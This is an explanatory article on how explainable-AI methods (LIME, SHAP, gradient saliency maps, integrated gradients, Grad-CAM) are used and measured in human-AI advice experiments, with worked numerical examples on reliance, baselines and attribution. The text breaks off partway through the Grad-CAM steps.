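# Saliency maps, feature attributions and other AI explanations in human-AI advice experiments

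## How an advice experiment works and what the explanation is for

Machine learning models now recommend answers in medicine, lending, hiring and criminal justice, though a person usually makes the final decision. Many of these models are too complex for anyone to understand by inspecting them. Explainable AI is a field that develops methods for explaining a model's output in terms people can understand. An advice experiment tests whether such an explanation helps the person deciding. Participants see an AI model's recommended answer to a case, with or without an explanation, and then make the decision. In *Towards a Science of Human-AI Decision Making*, Lai, Chen and colleagues (2021) surveyed more than 100 papers that study decisions of this kind.

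The explanations take several forms. A feature attribution assigns each feature of the input, such as a word in a review or a defendant's age, a number for its contribution to the prediction. A saliency map shows these numbers as a heatmap over an image. A counterfactual explanation describes a small change to the input that would have changed the output. Other explanations present similar cases with known answers, or a written argument for the recommended answer, called a rationale.

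### One trial

*Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?* (Bansal, Wu and colleagues, 2020) shows what a participant typically does in an advice experiment. The participant reads 50 book reviews, one at a time, and decides whether each is mostly positive or mostly negative. The review is on the left of the screen, and two answer buttons are on the right. An AI called Marvin appears above the button it recommends, with a confidence score underneath. In one trial, Marvin wrongly recommends "positive" with 62.7% confidence. The most positive sentence of the review is highlighted in the colour of the "positive" button. Because Marvin's confidence is low, the most negative sentence is also highlighted, as a counter-argument. The participant presses a button and immediately learns whether the answer was correct, then moves on to the next review.

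The pay scheme encouraged participants to think about their decisions. They earned five cents for each correct decision, plus a bonus of 50 cents if their overall accuracy was above 90%, or a dollar if it was above 95%. Bansal and colleagues chose the reviews so that Marvin was right on 84% of them, close to the accuracy of unassisted people in pilot studies, so a participant who simply copied Marvin could not earn a bonus.

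In the trial above, one of the researchers had chosen the coloured sentences by hand. Other participants saw short phrases picked out by LIME, a widely used attribution method. LIME's explanations are post-hoc, meaning that a separate procedure generates them after the model has been trained. Some simple models don't need such a procedure. A linear model's coefficients, for example, already show how it weighs each feature. LIME's explanations are also local, meaning that each concerns one prediction, whereas a global explanation describes the whole model. Advice experiments mostly use local explanations, which suit participants who decide one case at a time.

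In some experiments, the researchers write the recommendations and explanations themselves instead of using a working model, which lets them choose exactly which recommendations are wrong. Lai and colleagues caution that explanations made this way can differ from those that real methods produce.

Experiments also differ in when the advice arrives. In the concurrent design, which Bansal and colleagues used, the case and the recommendation appear together. In the sequential design, the participant first answers alone, then sees the advice, then gives a final answer. This lets researchers see whether the advice changed anyone's mind. *Appropriate Reliance on AI Advice* (Schemmer, Kühl and colleagues, 2023) traces the sequential design to older psychological research on advice between people, in which a "judge" receives the opinion of an "advisor" and remains responsible for the decision. But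 *AI Reliance and Decision Quality* (Schoeffer, Jakubik and colleagues, 2025) notes that people may cling to their first answer in this design, and that many real decisions don't include an independent first step.

### The standard tasks

A few tasks recur throughout this research:

- **Recidivism:** predict from a defendant's profile whether police will rearrest the person within two years.
- **Income:** predict from a personal profile whether someone earns more than $50,000 a year.
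- **Fake reviews:** decide whether a hotel review is genuine or deceptive.
- **Sentiment:** decide whether a review of a film, book or beer is positive or negative.
- **Image classification:** name what a photograph shows, such as a horse or a train.
- **Medical images:** judge whether an X-ray, a tissue sample or a picture of the skin shows disease.

Lai and colleagues distinguish two kinds of task, and the difference matters for explanations. In sentiment and ordinary image classification, the correct answer comes from human judgment, and the model imitates an ability that people already have. In predicting recidivism or income and detecting fake reviews, the correct answer depends on events rather than the participant's judgment, and a model may pick up patterns that people miss. For example, unassisted people do little better than guessing at spotting fake hotel reviews. An explanation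 could teach them something, but they would also struggle to tell whether an unfamiliar pattern is real or an accident of the data.

Researchers often choose tasks for which datasets are freely available, and the participants are seldom professionals. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026) reviewed 22 experiments that measured how well people followed correct advice and rejected incorrect advice, and 20 of them used novices. Studies of medical images sometimes use experts. For example, one of the datasets that *Beyond AI advice* (2026) reanalyses consists of decisions by expert dermatologists. Findings about crowd workers who sort beer reviews may not apply to judges or radiologists, who know more about their task and have more to lose from a mistake.

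### Which groups to compare

A full experiment would compare five conditions, though few studies include all of them. One group of participants works alone, a second sees only the AI's recommendation, a third also sees a confidence score, and a fourth sees both of these and an explanation. The fifth condition is the AI alone, which needs no participants because the researchers can count how often its recommendations were right on the same cases.

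To isolate the effect of the explanation, researchers have to compare people who see an explanation with the advice to people who see the same advice alone. *Explanations are a Means to an End* (2025) defines the behavioural value of an explanation as the average difference in accuracy between decisions made with it and without it. Everything else on the screen has to be the same for both groups. If the group with explanations also sees confidence scores, the control group must see them too, or the measured effect of the explanation will include the effect of the scores.

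Comparing explained advice with no advice measures the combined effect of the recommendation and the explanation. Suppose the AI is right on 85% of cases and unaided participants on 55%. Almost any display that includes the recommendation will raise their accuracy, even if the explanation is worthless. For this reason, Haag (2026), in *How explanations from XAI-based decision support affect human task performance*, pools the results of 33 studies but analyses this comparison separately from the one between explained and unexplained advice.

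Bansal and colleagues asked whether an explanation adds anything to a recommendation that already comes with the model's confidence score. This is a slightly stricter test than comparing against a recommendation alone, and they left out the group that would have seen only that. Most models can supply a confidence score, and participants can already treat a low score as a warning to be careful.

Researchers usually assign each participant to only one condition, because someone who has already judged 50 cases with explanations has learned something about the task and the AI, and would carry that knowledge into the next condition. Some designs vary two things at once. In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree*, Mishra, Holstein and colleagues (2026) had 240 people judge used-car prices with AI advice. Some received explanations and some did not, and half of each group also saw the AI's separate conclusions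 from the photographs and the technical specifications. The researchers could therefore measure the effect of explanations both with and without those separate conclusions. One experiment in *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026) reveals the prediction first and then the explanation, so that each participant serves as their own control.

### Over-reliance, under-reliance and complementary performance

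In this literature, reliance means following the AI's advice, whatever the participant feels about the AI. Trust is the participant's attitude toward the AI, which may not match their reliance. Over-reliance means accepting wrong advice, and under-reliance means rejecting correct advice. Complementary performance means that the person and the AI together do better than either would alone.

An invented example shows why researchers need all three terms. It has 100 cases, each with two possible answers. The AI is right on 80 of them, and a person working alone is right on 70. Three groups receive the AI's advice, one of them without an explanation.

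| What the group sees | Right advice accepted | Right advice rejected | Wrong advice accepted | Wrong advice rejected | Correct decisions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recommendation only | 64 | 16 | 8 | 12 | 76 |
| Recommendation and explanation A | 72 | 8 | 16 | 4 | 76 |
| Recommendation and explanation B | 72 | 8 | 8 | 12 | 84 |

A decision is correct when the participant accepts right advice or rejects wrong advice, so the last column adds the second and fifth. Accuracy was 76% both with and without explanation A, but reliance changed. Under-reliance fell from 16 of the 80 right recommendations (20%) to 8 (10%), while over-reliance rose from 8 of the 20 wrong recommendations (40%) to 16 (80%). Explanation A made people agree with the AI more often whether it was right or wrong, and the gains and losses happened to cancel. With a more accurate AI, the same shift would have raised accuracy,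 and a researcher might have concluded that the explanation helped people judge the advice. Mishra and colleagues make this point about team accuracy in general. They note that a gain can come from following right advice more often or from telling right and wrong advice apart, and that researchers cannot tell which from the total alone.

Explanation B reduced under-reliance but did not change over-reliance. Its group reached 84%, above both the AI's 80% and the unaided person's 70%, and so achieved complementary performance. The other two groups did better than the unaided person but worse than the AI alone. Results like theirs were common in early studies, where the AI was often far more accurate than the participants. Bansal and colleagues therefore matched the accuracy of the AI and the participants, so that a team would have room to beat both.

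Measuring only how often people follow the advice is no safer than measuring only how often they decide correctly. *An Empirical Evaluation of Predicted Outcomes as Explanations in Human-AI Decision-Making* (2022) gives the example of an AI that is right two thirds of the time. If people follow it in two thirds of cases, their accuracy can range from 33.3%, when all the advice they reject is right, to 100%, when all the advice they reject is wrong.

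The table cannot show why somebody accepted the advice. A participant who would have given the same wrong answer unaided counts as over-reliant, even though the AI did not mislead them. Schemmer and colleagues use the sequential design to remove such cases, counting only trials on which the first answer and the advice disagree and checking whether the participant switched. Over-reliance in this narrower sense means giving up a correct first answer for wrong advice, and under-reliance means keeping a wrong first answer despite correct advice. Percentages from sequential and concurrent experiments therefore measure somewhat different things, even when papers give them the same name. Recording the first answer also lets researchers estimate how well a team could have done by combining the person's and the AI's information optimally, a benchmark that *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring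 AI Reliance* (2024) proposes.

Fok and Weld (2023), in *In Search of Verifiability*, object to grading reliance by outcome. Suppose two loan applicants have identical files and the AI gives the same recommendation for both, but one later defaults and the other repays. Accepting the advice then counts as appropriate in one case and as over-reliance in the other, although nobody could have told the two cases apart at the time. Fok and Weld would instead call reliance appropriate when the person defers to whichever party is more likely to be right, given what is known when they decide. This is a fair criticism of how researchers label single decisions, especially in tasks like predicting recidivism, where chance plays a large part. The rates in the table are still informative over many cases, because an explanation that helps people tell correct advice from incorrect advice should still affect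 the two kinds of error differently.

Good reliance also does not guarantee a good answer when a task has more than two options. Fok and Weld imagine an AI that sorts images into 1,000 categories and is right only 10% of the time. Two people use it, one who is 80% accurate alone and one who is 50% accurate alone. Both can tell perfectly when the AI is right, and they accept its advice only then. Their accuracy rises only to 82% and 55%, because after rejecting a wrong category they must still find the correct one themselves.

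### Three questions about an explanation

An explanation can be good or bad in at least three respects, and each calls for a different test.

1. Does it describe the model correctly? Researchers call this faithfulness. For a highlighted review, it asks whether the coloured words are the ones that actually drove the prediction.
2. Does it let a person predict the model? In a forward simulation test, participants see an input and an explanation and have to say what the model will answer, whether or not that answer is true.
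3. Does it let a person check the answer? This is verification: establishing whether the recommendation is correct, ideally with less effort than solving the problem from scratch.

An explanation can succeed on one of these questions and fail on another. The full list of weights in a large linear model is a perfectly faithful account of it, but, as Fok and Weld note, nobody could use thousands of numbers to check a single answer. An argument written after the model has answered may have nothing to do with how the model reached that answer, yet contain a step that anyone can confirm. Someone who has learned that a model always calls long reviews negative can predict its label for the next long review without knowing whether that review is really negative. Haag's analysis excludes experiments in which participants had to guess the model's output, because success in them does not measure correct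 decisions.

Advice experiments score people on whether their decisions are correct, so they come closest to measuring whether an explanation helps people verify the AI's advice. But most of the explanations they use come from methods that aim to describe the model. Researchers expected a description to help with checking because people often judge a conclusion by the reasons behind it. Bansal and colleagues describe the hope that people can use an explanation to decide when to be sceptical, for instance when it doesn't "make sense". Fok and Weld give the example of a model that diagnoses lung cancer from a scan and highlights a mark outside the lung. A doctor who sees this has reason to doubt the diagnosis, even without knowing the right one. In tasks where models find patterns that people miss, researchers also hoped that explanations would teach people some of those patterns.

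The expectation depends on wrong recommendations coming with reasons that look worse than the reasons for right ones, and on the participant knowing enough to notice. Marvin's mistake on the book review met the second condition, since anyone who can read can judge a review, but not the first. The sentence in the "positive" colour was the most positive one in the review, even though the review as a whole was negative.

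## Feature attributions for tables and text

The numbers in a feature attribution mean different things depending on how the method defines a contribution. For the simplest models, the definition is almost obvious.

### Linear models

A linear model multiplies each feature by a fixed weight and adds the results to a constant. Suppose a lender estimates an applicant's risk of default, in percentage points, as 30 + 8 × (missed payments) − 0.5 × (age). For an applicant aged 40 with two missed payments, the estimate is 30 + 16 − 20 = 26. The missed payments contribute +16 and age contributes −20. Weight times value is an exact attribution here, because the contributions and the constant add up to the prediction and changing one feature changes only its own contribution.

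Even so, the −20 for age comes from comparing the applicant with somebody aged zero. Comparing them with the average applicant would make more sense. A feature's contribution is then its weight times the difference between this applicant's value and the average value. *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions* (Lundberg and Lee, 2017), which introduced the attribution method SHAP, derives this formula for linear models with independent features.

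If the baseline is instead the average applicant, who is 45 years old and has 0.5 missed payments, age contributes −0.5 × (40 − 45) = +2.5 and missed payments contribute 8 × 1.5 = +12. These add up to 14.5, the gap between this applicant's 26 and the average applicant's 11.5. Age lowered the risk when the baseline was a row of zeros and now raises it, although the model and the applicant are the same.

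### A model with an interaction

Most models that need explaining are not linear, and then the effect of one feature can depend on the others. Here is a small invented case, in which the risk of default in points is

10 + 20a + 10b + 30ab

The variable a is 1 if the borrower has missed payments, and b is 1 if the borrower has high debt. Otherwise, each is 0.

| Borrower | Predicted risk |
|---|---|
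| Neither problem | 10 |
| Missed payments only | 30 |
| High debt only | 20 |
| Both problems | 70 |

The 30ab term is an interaction, because its 30 points appear only when both problems are present. A borrower with both has a risk 60 points higher than a borrower with neither. Missed payments could account for 20 of those points, the increase for a borrower without high debt, or 50, the increase for a borrower who already has it. A feature attribution gives each feature only one number, so every method needs a rule for turning the 20 and the 50 into one.

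### LIME

*Why Should I Trust You?* (Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, 2016) introduced LIME (Local Interpretable Model-agnostic Explanations). LIME works on any model because it only needs to send inputs and read the outputs. It relies on the idea that even a complicated model may behave almost like a linear one for inputs similar to the case being explained.

1. It makes many copies of the text, each with a random selection of words deleted.
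2. It runs the model on every copy and records the output, such as the probability that the review is positive.
3. It gives each copy a weight, which is larger the more closely the copy resembles the original.
4. It fits a linear model that predicts the recorded outputs from which words are present, with the heavily weighted copies counting most. The coefficients of this linear model are the explanation.

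Formally, LIME looks for the simple model g that minimises

Σ π(z) × (f(z) − g(z′))² + Ω(g)

The sum runs over the altered copies. For each copy z, f(z) is the output of the original model, and g(z′) is the simple model's estimate from the list z′ of words still present. The weight is π(z) = exp(−D² / σ²), where D is the distance between the copy and the original text, and σ is the kernel width. The last term, Ω(g), penalises complexity. For text, it limits the explanation to a chosen maximum number of words. LIME approximates the solution by first selecting the words and then fitting their coefficients.

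In one of the paper's examples, a classifier sorts newsgroup posts into "Christianity" and "Atheism" and is right on 94% of held-out test posts. For one post, LIME gives high importance to the words "Posting", "Host" and "Re", which come from the message headers and have nothing to do with religion. "Posting" appears in 22% of the training examples, and 99% of those are in the atheism class. LIME's explanation revealed that the classifier relied on an accidental pattern in the dataset, which the accuracy figure did not show.

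The kernel width determines how much of the model's behaviour the simple model has to fit. The borrower with both problems has four versions: the original, two with one problem removed, and one with both removed. Suppose LIME samples all four equally often, D² is the number of problems removed, and there is no penalty term.

| Kernel width σ | Weight with one problem removed | Weight with both removed | Missed payments | High debt |
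|---|---|---|---|---|
| Very large | 1 | 1 | 35 | 25 |
| 1 | 0.37 | 0.14 | 42 | 32 |
| Very small | Close to 0 | Far closer to 0 | 50 | 40 |

With a very wide kernel, all four versions count equally, and the coefficient for missed payments is the average of 20 and 50. With a very narrow kernel, the version without either problem hardly counts, so the coefficients approach 50 and 40, the drops in risk from removing one problem at a time. These coefficients describe the model well near this borrower but poorly further away, since they imply a risk of −20 for somebody with neither problem. The width would not matter if the model were linear, and *An Analysis of LIME for Text Data* (2020) found that a wider kernel hardly changed the explanations of linear models.

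*Looking Deeper into Tabular LIME* (Garreau and von Luxburg, 2020) mathematically analyses how the standard software handles tables. By default, the software divides each numerical feature into four ranges that hold equal shares of the data. The explanation then concerns a range, such as "age between 38 and 47", rather than an exact value. To create altered rows, the software draws each feature separately, ignoring correlations between features. It weights each row by how many of its features fall outside the original's ranges. With d features, the default kernel width is √(0.75d), so under the paper's formula a row that falls outside the original's range on every feature still receives about 51% of the full weight. This makes the default explanation much less local than the method's name suggests.

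They found, reassuringly, that features the model doesn't use get a coefficient of zero, apart from sampling noise, and that for a linear model the coefficients are proportional to the true weights. But two applicants whose features fall in the same ranges get the same explanation, even if the model's predictions for them differ. In one test on a linear model, using five ranges instead of four brought every coefficient close to zero. On a model trained on wine data, one coefficient changed sign as they varied the kernel width, so the same feature could appear as a reason for or against the prediction.

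Garreau and von Luxburg recommend wide kernels, partly because all the coefficients vanish when the kernel is very narrow. *OptiLIME* (2020) notes that a wider kernel makes the explanation more stable from one run to the next, but the simple model then matches the original less closely around the case. No width is correct in general. Ribeiro and colleagues acknowledge that a model may be so irregular, even close to the case, that no linear model describes it faithfully. They suggest measuring how well the simple model fits and showing this to the user.

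### Shapley values

SHAP (SHapley Additive exPlanations) uses a rule from game theory that Lloyd Shapley proposed in 1953 for dividing a team's winnings among its players when each player's contribution depends on who else is playing. In SHAP the features are the players, and the winnings are the difference between the model's prediction and its output at the baseline.

The calculation starts from the baseline and switches the features to the borrower's values one at a time, recording how much each switch changes the output. Since the result depends on the order, the calculation averages over all possible orders. With a baseline of a = b = 0, the borrower with both problems has two possible orders, a first or b first.

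| Order | Change from missed payments | Change from high debt |
|---|---|---|
| Missed payments first | 10 → 30, so +20 | 30 → 70, so +40 |
| High debt first | 20 → 70, so +50 | 10 → 20, so +10 |
| Average (Shapley value) | +35 | +25 |

The general formula for the Shapley value of feature i among d features is

φᵢ = Σ [ |S|! × (d − |S| − 1)! / d! ] × [ v(S with i) − v(S) ]

S is a set of features that does not contain i, |S| is the number of features in it, and v(S) is the model's output when only those features are present. The sum runs over every such set. The first bracket is the share of all feature orders in which exactly the features in S come before i, which is one half for each set in the borrower example. The second bracket is the change in output from adding feature i to S.

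The Shapley values add up to the gap between the prediction and the baseline output: 35 + 25 = 70 − 10. This is always true, because the steps lead from the baseline to the prediction whatever the order of the features. LIME's coefficients don't necessarily add up to this gap. With the very narrow kernel, they are 50 and 40, which add up to 90 rather than 60.

The sum is correct because the rule splits the interaction between the two features. Missed payments get their own 20 points plus half of the shared 30, for a total of 35, and high debt gets its own 10 plus the other half, for a total of 25. But if this borrower had no missed payments, the predicted risk would fall by 50 points, from 70 to 20, because all of the shared 30 would disappear along with the 20. Removing high debt instead would lower the risk by 40 points.

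Shapley proved that only one rule satisfies these four conditions: the contributions add up to the total, two interchangeable players receive the same amount, a player who never changes anything receives nothing, and a player's contribution to two games combined is the sum of their contributions to each. Lundberg and Lee give a similar proof for attributions and show that LIME, with its usual settings, violates at least one of their conditions.

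How much this uniqueness matters depends on whether the conditions suit the purpose. Kumar, Venkatasubramanian and colleagues (2020), in *Problems with Shapley-value-based explanations as feature importance measures*, question the condition about combined games, which makes good sense for models that are sums but much less for others. In their example, a model multiplies several independent features that each average zero, and every feature receives the same Shapley value even if one is far larger than the rest. The proof also takes the function v as given, so someone still has to choose the baseline and decide what it means for a feature to be absent.

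### Choosing the baseline

The table below explains the same prediction, a risk of 70 for the borrower with both problems, against four baselines. The last baseline is a set of 100 invented past borrowers: 60 with neither problem, 20 with high debt only, 10 with missed payments only and 10 with both.

| Baseline | Output at baseline | Missed payments | High debt | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neither problem | 10 | 35 | 25 | 60 |
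| High debt only | 20 | 50 | 0 | 50 |
| Missed payments only | 30 | 0 | 40 | 40 |
| 100 past borrowers | 20 | 31 | 19 | 50 |

When the borrower is compared with somebody who has only high debt, high debt gets an attribution of zero, because both borrowers have it. High debt still affects the prediction, since removing it would lower the risk by 40 points. The figures for the 100 past borrowers are averages over the individual comparisons. *Explaining a Series of Models by Propagating Shapley Values* (2021) proves that this averaging gives the correct Shapley values for a set of baselines, if the method fills in absent features from the set without regard to the features that are present.

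All four rows are correct. Each explains why the risk is 70 for this borrower rather than the risk for a different baseline borrower. *The Explanation Game* (2019) therefore argues that the person who receives the explanation should choose the baseline deliberately. A rejected applicant might want a comparison with accepted applicants, while a bank that monitors its portfolio might prefer the average customer. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (Sarpong and Commey, 2026), a survey of attribution methods, makes this dependence on the baseline its central point. It concludes that no method is free of assumptions and that researchers should report the baseline together with the attributions.

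A natural baseline is often hard to find. A borrower can have zero debt but not an age of zero, and a set of average values may not describe any real borrower. For text, one can delete words or replace them with neutral ones. *Shapley in Context* (2026), which explains predictions about financial language, measures each word against a baseline text.

### Simulating an absent feature

Most models can't run with a feature missing, so the software has to fill in a value. With a single baseline, it uses the baseline's value. With a set of past borrowers, it has two main options, which give the same results only if the features are independent.

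The marginal approach fills in absent features with values from randomly chosen past borrowers, regardless of the values of the present features. This can produce impossible combinations. If the present features include an age of 22, and the software draws years of employment from a 60-year-old, the model's input may describe a 22-year-old who has worked for 35 years. Kumar and colleagues object that such cases were not in the training data, so the model's outputs for them may have little to do with what it learned, yet those outputs affect the explanation.

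The conditional approach draws only from borrowers who resemble this one on the features that are present. This avoids impossible borrowers but depends on how every combination of features relates to the rest. *Computing Conditional Shapley Values Using Tabular Foundation Models* (2026) notes that these relationships are usually unknown and have to be estimated. When few records match a combination, the estimates become unreliable, and *The many Shapley values for model explanation* (2019) shows that the resulting attributions can be counterintuitive.

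The conditional approach can also give credit to a feature that the model does not use. Suppose a model looks only at missed payments, and the borrowers with missed payments are exactly the ones who have paid late fees. Late fees then predict the model's output as well as missed payments do, so the conditional approach divides the credit equally between them, while the marginal approach gives late fees none. Kumar and colleagues report that researchers disagree about which approach is better. Some call it paradoxical to credit an unused feature, while others find it useful because it can expose a model that relies on a stand-in for a protected characteristic such as race. The marginal approach seems less misleading for someone who wants to know what the model computes.

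The name SHAP covers both approaches. Lundberg and Lee define SHAP values with the conditional approach, but their general-purpose algorithm, Kernel SHAP, assumes that features are independent and so computes the marginal version. Oliveira e Silva, Jesus and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking XAI Evaluation*, compare eight variants, which fill gaps with zeros, averages, random values within a range, or several kinds of draws from the data. The term "SHAP values" is therefore not fully defined unless a paper specifies which variant it used.

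### Why the software approximates

The exact formula needs the model's output for every possible set of present features. There are 4 such sets for two features, about a million for 20, and about 18 quadrillion for the 54 features in the card-fraud data that Oliveira e Silva and colleagues use. With a set of baselines, each output is an average over many runs of the model.

Kernel SHAP therefore evaluates only a sample of the sets and fits a weighted linear model to the outputs, much as LIME does. Lundberg and Lee derived the weights that make this procedure return the Shapley values if it uses all the sets. LIME gives the most weight to copies that keep almost everything, whereas Kernel SHAP gives high weight both to sets with almost all the features and to sets with almost none. With ten features, a set of one or nine gets 70 times the weight of a set of five. For models built from decision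 trees, a faster algorithm called TreeSHAP avoids the sampling by using the trees' structure.

Sampling makes the results vary. *Explanation Multiplicity in SHAP* (2026) traces differences between explanations of the same case to random choices of feature sets, random choices of background records and randomness in model training. Taking more samples reduces variation from the first two sources but does not correct a badly chosen baseline. Different methods can also give different attributions for the same prediction, even when each computes them exactly.

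### Bar charts and highlighted words

Participants in experiments rarely see a full list of attributions. For tables, they usually see a bar chart with one bar per feature. The bar's length shows the size of the contribution, and its colour or direction shows the sign. For text, the software highlights the words with the largest attributions. Ribeiro and colleagues use both displays, putting a bar chart of the most important words next to the passage, where the same words are highlighted in the colour of the class they support.

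Oliveira e Silva and colleagues modelled their display on the tools of professional fraud analysts. It shows the model's risk score, bars for the four features with the largest attributions, and short sentences generated from them, such as "Age value of 70 is high". In the card-fraud task, the chart omits 50 of the 54 features. The visible bars therefore may not add up to the difference between the prediction and the baseline, and many small omitted contributions in the opposite direction could outweigh them. The sentence about age gives neither the size of the contribution nor the baseline.

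Some displays also leave out the sign. In *CoAX*, Bin Rawshan, Wang and Lim (2026) compare signed bars with a simpler chart that shows only how strongly each feature supports the prediction. They asked 20 students to think aloud while working out what a model would predict. With signed bars, the students added up the support for each answer, though they often looked only at the longest bars, and one judged which colour there was more of. Counting bars can give the wrong answer when one long bar outweighs three short ones. With the unsigned chart, some students had to recall from earlier cases which answer each feature pointed to, and others looked for patterns in the importance scores while ignoring the feature values.

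Highlighting can also hide how much each word contributes. If every selected word gets the same shade, a word that contributes 30 points looks the same as one that contributes 5. Varying the shade helps, but people can compare the lengths of two bars more precisely than two shades of a color.

A bar chart of this kind cannot show interactions. A different model, with the risk equal to 10 + 35a + 25b, also predicts 70 for this borrower and produces the same bars of 35 and 25. Removing missed payments would lower the risk by 35 points in that model and by 50 in the original, but a person who sees only the chart cannot tell the two models apart. Researchers have extended Shapley values to pairs and larger groups of features, but the number of pairs grows quickly, reaching 1,431 for 54 features.

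Interactions are common in text because words change each other's meaning. Suppose a model gives a review that contains "not bad" a 70% chance of being positive. Without "not" the chance is 10%, without "bad" it is 40%, and without either word it is 50%. Measured against the version without either word, the Shapley values are +25 points for "not" and −5 points for "bad". The display would colour "bad" as weak evidence against a positive review. Yet "bad" raises the chance in this review, since deleting it would lower the chance from 70% to 40%.

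### What an attribution states

The model's output for this borrower differs by 60 points from its output for a borrower with neither problem, and the Shapley rule assigns 35 of those points to missed payments. The label on the borrower's first bar, "missed payments: +35", suggests a good deal more than this statement about the model's output, which relies on a particular comparison and a rule for dividing the difference.

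The bar for missed payments doesn't show that they make people default, because the model may only have found that the two go together. Garreau and von Luxburg recall a model that predicted the risk of death from pneumonia and assigned a lower risk to patients with asthma, perhaps because these patients had received faster treatment. An attribution could correctly show that asthma lowered the predicted risk, but a doctor who concluded that asthma protects against pneumonia, and therefore delayed treatment, would endanger the patient. Sarpong and Commey add that attributions support causal conclusions only under assumptions about how the data arose, which researchers rarely state and which are even less often true.

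Readers can also mistake the bar for the effect of changing the feature. The borrower example shows that this reading can get the size of the effect wrong, and Kumar and colleagues show that it can get the direction wrong too. Their model has a single input x, which averages zero across the population, and its score is 2 − (x − 1)². Somebody with x = 1 gets a score of 2, the highest possible, while the average score is 0, so the Shapley value of x is +2. Since x is above average and its contribution is positive, this person might try to raise x further, but any change in either direction would lower the score. The effect of changing one feature while keeping the others fixed is only one of the differences that a Shapley value averages, so readers generally cannot recover it from the average.

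In an advice experiment, the most important misreading is to treat a sensible-looking attribution as a sign that the answer is right. The calculation uses the model's output and not the true outcome, so the contributions add up to the prediction even when it is wrong. The borrower's bars would be 35 and 25 whether the borrower later defaulted or repaid in full.

In the newsgroup example, the importance of "Posting" and "Host" was a reason to distrust the classifier as a whole. A reader would still have had to read the particular post to find out whether it was about atheism. The opposite inference, that a model is trustworthy because its features are familiar, is common even among professionals. Kumar and colleagues cite research in which many data scientists misunderstood what SHAP values represent and still used them to decide whether a model was ready for use.

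## Saliency maps for images

A colour photograph of 224 × 224 pixels gives an image classifier more than 150,000 numbers, three for each pixel (its brightness in red, green and blue). A bar chart with that many bars would be unreadable, so a saliency map shows the attributions as colours on the photograph itself.

The saliency maps in advice experiments show which parts of an image influenced a model's output. These can be quite different from the parts people look at, which is what a saliency map shows in research on human vision. *Grad-CAM* (Selvaraju, Cogswell and colleagues, 2016) introduced one of the most widely used methods for making these maps. It compared the maps for a model that answers questions about pictures with records of where people looked to answer the same questions. Across 1,374 pairs of question and picture, the rank correlation was 0.136, where 0 means no relation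 and 1 means the same ordering.

A classifier receives all the pixels at once, including the ones that stay dark on a saliency map, so people are speaking only metaphorically when they say, as they often do, that the map shows where the model "looks".

### Input gradients

*Deep Inside Convolutional Networks* (Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman, 2013) describes the simplest kind of map. A classifier computes a score for every class it knows and answers with the highest-scoring class. The map for one class, such as "dog", shows how quickly the dog score would change if each pixel became slightly brighter or darker. If the score were a linear function of the pixels, these rates of change would simply be the weights. A deep network is not linear, but very close to the given image I₀ a linear function approximates it:

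S(I) ≈ w · I + b, where w = ∂S/∂I at I₀

The vector w is the gradient, with one number for each colour channel of each pixel. Backpropagation, the algorithm that computes derivatives during training, produces the whole gradient in one backward pass through the network, whereas LIME needs many runs of the classifier to fit its linear model.

Each pixel now has three numbers, and the map can show only one. Simonyan and colleagues take the largest after dropping the signs:

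M(pixel) = max(|w_red|, |w_green|, |w_blue|)

A pixel with gradients of +0.2 for red, −0.5 for green and +0.1 for blue gets the value 0.5, so the map does not show that more green would lower the score.

Simonyan and colleagues interpret a high value as meaning that a small change to the pixel would change the score a lot. The value measures how sensitive the score is to the pixel, not how much the pixel contributed to the score.

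### Saturation and integrated gradients

Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, show how far sensitivity and contribution can come apart, using a model with a single input:

f(x) = 1 − max(0, 1 − x)

Suppose x measures how strongly a dog's face appears in a picture, and a model's output rises from 0 to 1 as x rises from 0 to 1, then stays at 1. At x = 2, making the face slightly stronger or weaker doesn't change the output, so the gradient is 0 and the saliency map is blank. Yet the face accounts for all of the output, which would be 0 if x were 0. This problem is called saturation. Multiplying the gradient by the input, a common variant, does not help, because 2 × 0 is still 0.

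Their solution, integrated gradients, collects the gradients along a straight line from a baseline input x′ to the actual input x. The attribution of feature i is

(xᵢ − xᵢ′) × ∫₀¹ ∂F(x′ + α(x − x′))/∂xᵢ dα

For photographs, the usual baseline is a black image, so the line runs through increasingly bright versions of the photograph, from black at α = 0 to the original at α = 1. The integral is the average gradient over these versions, and the method multiplies it by the total change in the pixel's value.

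In the example, the baseline is 0 and the input at each point on the line is 2α. The gradient is 1 until α reaches 0.5 and 0 afterwards, so its average is 0.5. Multiplying by 2 − 0 gives an attribution of 1, which matches the rise in the output.

Software approximates the integral with a sum over evenly spaced steps. In this example, 10 steps give 0.8 and 100 steps give 0.98. Sundararajan and colleagues find that 20 to 300 steps usually bring the sum within 5% of the integral. Users can check the approximation because the exact attributions add up to the difference between the model's outputs for the image and the baseline.

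Shapley values have the same property but can divide the total differently. Suppose a model outputs the smaller of two inputs, which are both 0 at the baseline and 1 and 3 in the case being explained. Integrated gradients assigns the whole output of 1 to the first input, because that input is the smaller one all along the line from the baseline. The Shapley rule assigns half to each input. Sundararajan and colleagues consider the choice between these answers somewhat subjective. They also argued that integrated gradients is the only method of its type that satisfies certain conditions. Other researchers later found counterexamples to the uniqueness claims. *Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method* (Lundstrom and Razaviyayn, 2023) gives new sets of conditions that only integrated gradients satisfies within a class of methods.

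As with Shapley values, the result depends on the baseline. With a black baseline, any black pixel in the photograph gets an attribution of zero, because xᵢ − xᵢ′ is zero. If a classifier recognises a black mole on pale skin, the map will leave the mole's black pixels blank, however much the diagnosis depends on them. An image of random noise also contains no object and could serve as the baseline, though Sundararajan and colleagues note that a black baseline may give cleaner pictures of edges.

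### Grad-CAM

Grad-CAM explains convolutional networks using larger units than pixels. These networks process an image in layers, and each layer produces a set of feature maps, which are grids recording how strongly a learned pattern occurs at each position. Early layers respond to simple patterns such as edges, and later ones to parts of objects. Grad-CAM uses the last convolutional layer, whose feature maps capture the most meaningful patterns and still record where they occur.

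1. It runs the image through the network and records the feature maps A¹, A², and so on.
2. It computes the gradient of the class score yᶜ with respect to every cell of every feature map. The average over the Z cells of map k is that map's weight: αₖᶜ = (1/Z) Σᵢⱼ ∂yᶜ/∂Aᵏᵢⱼ.
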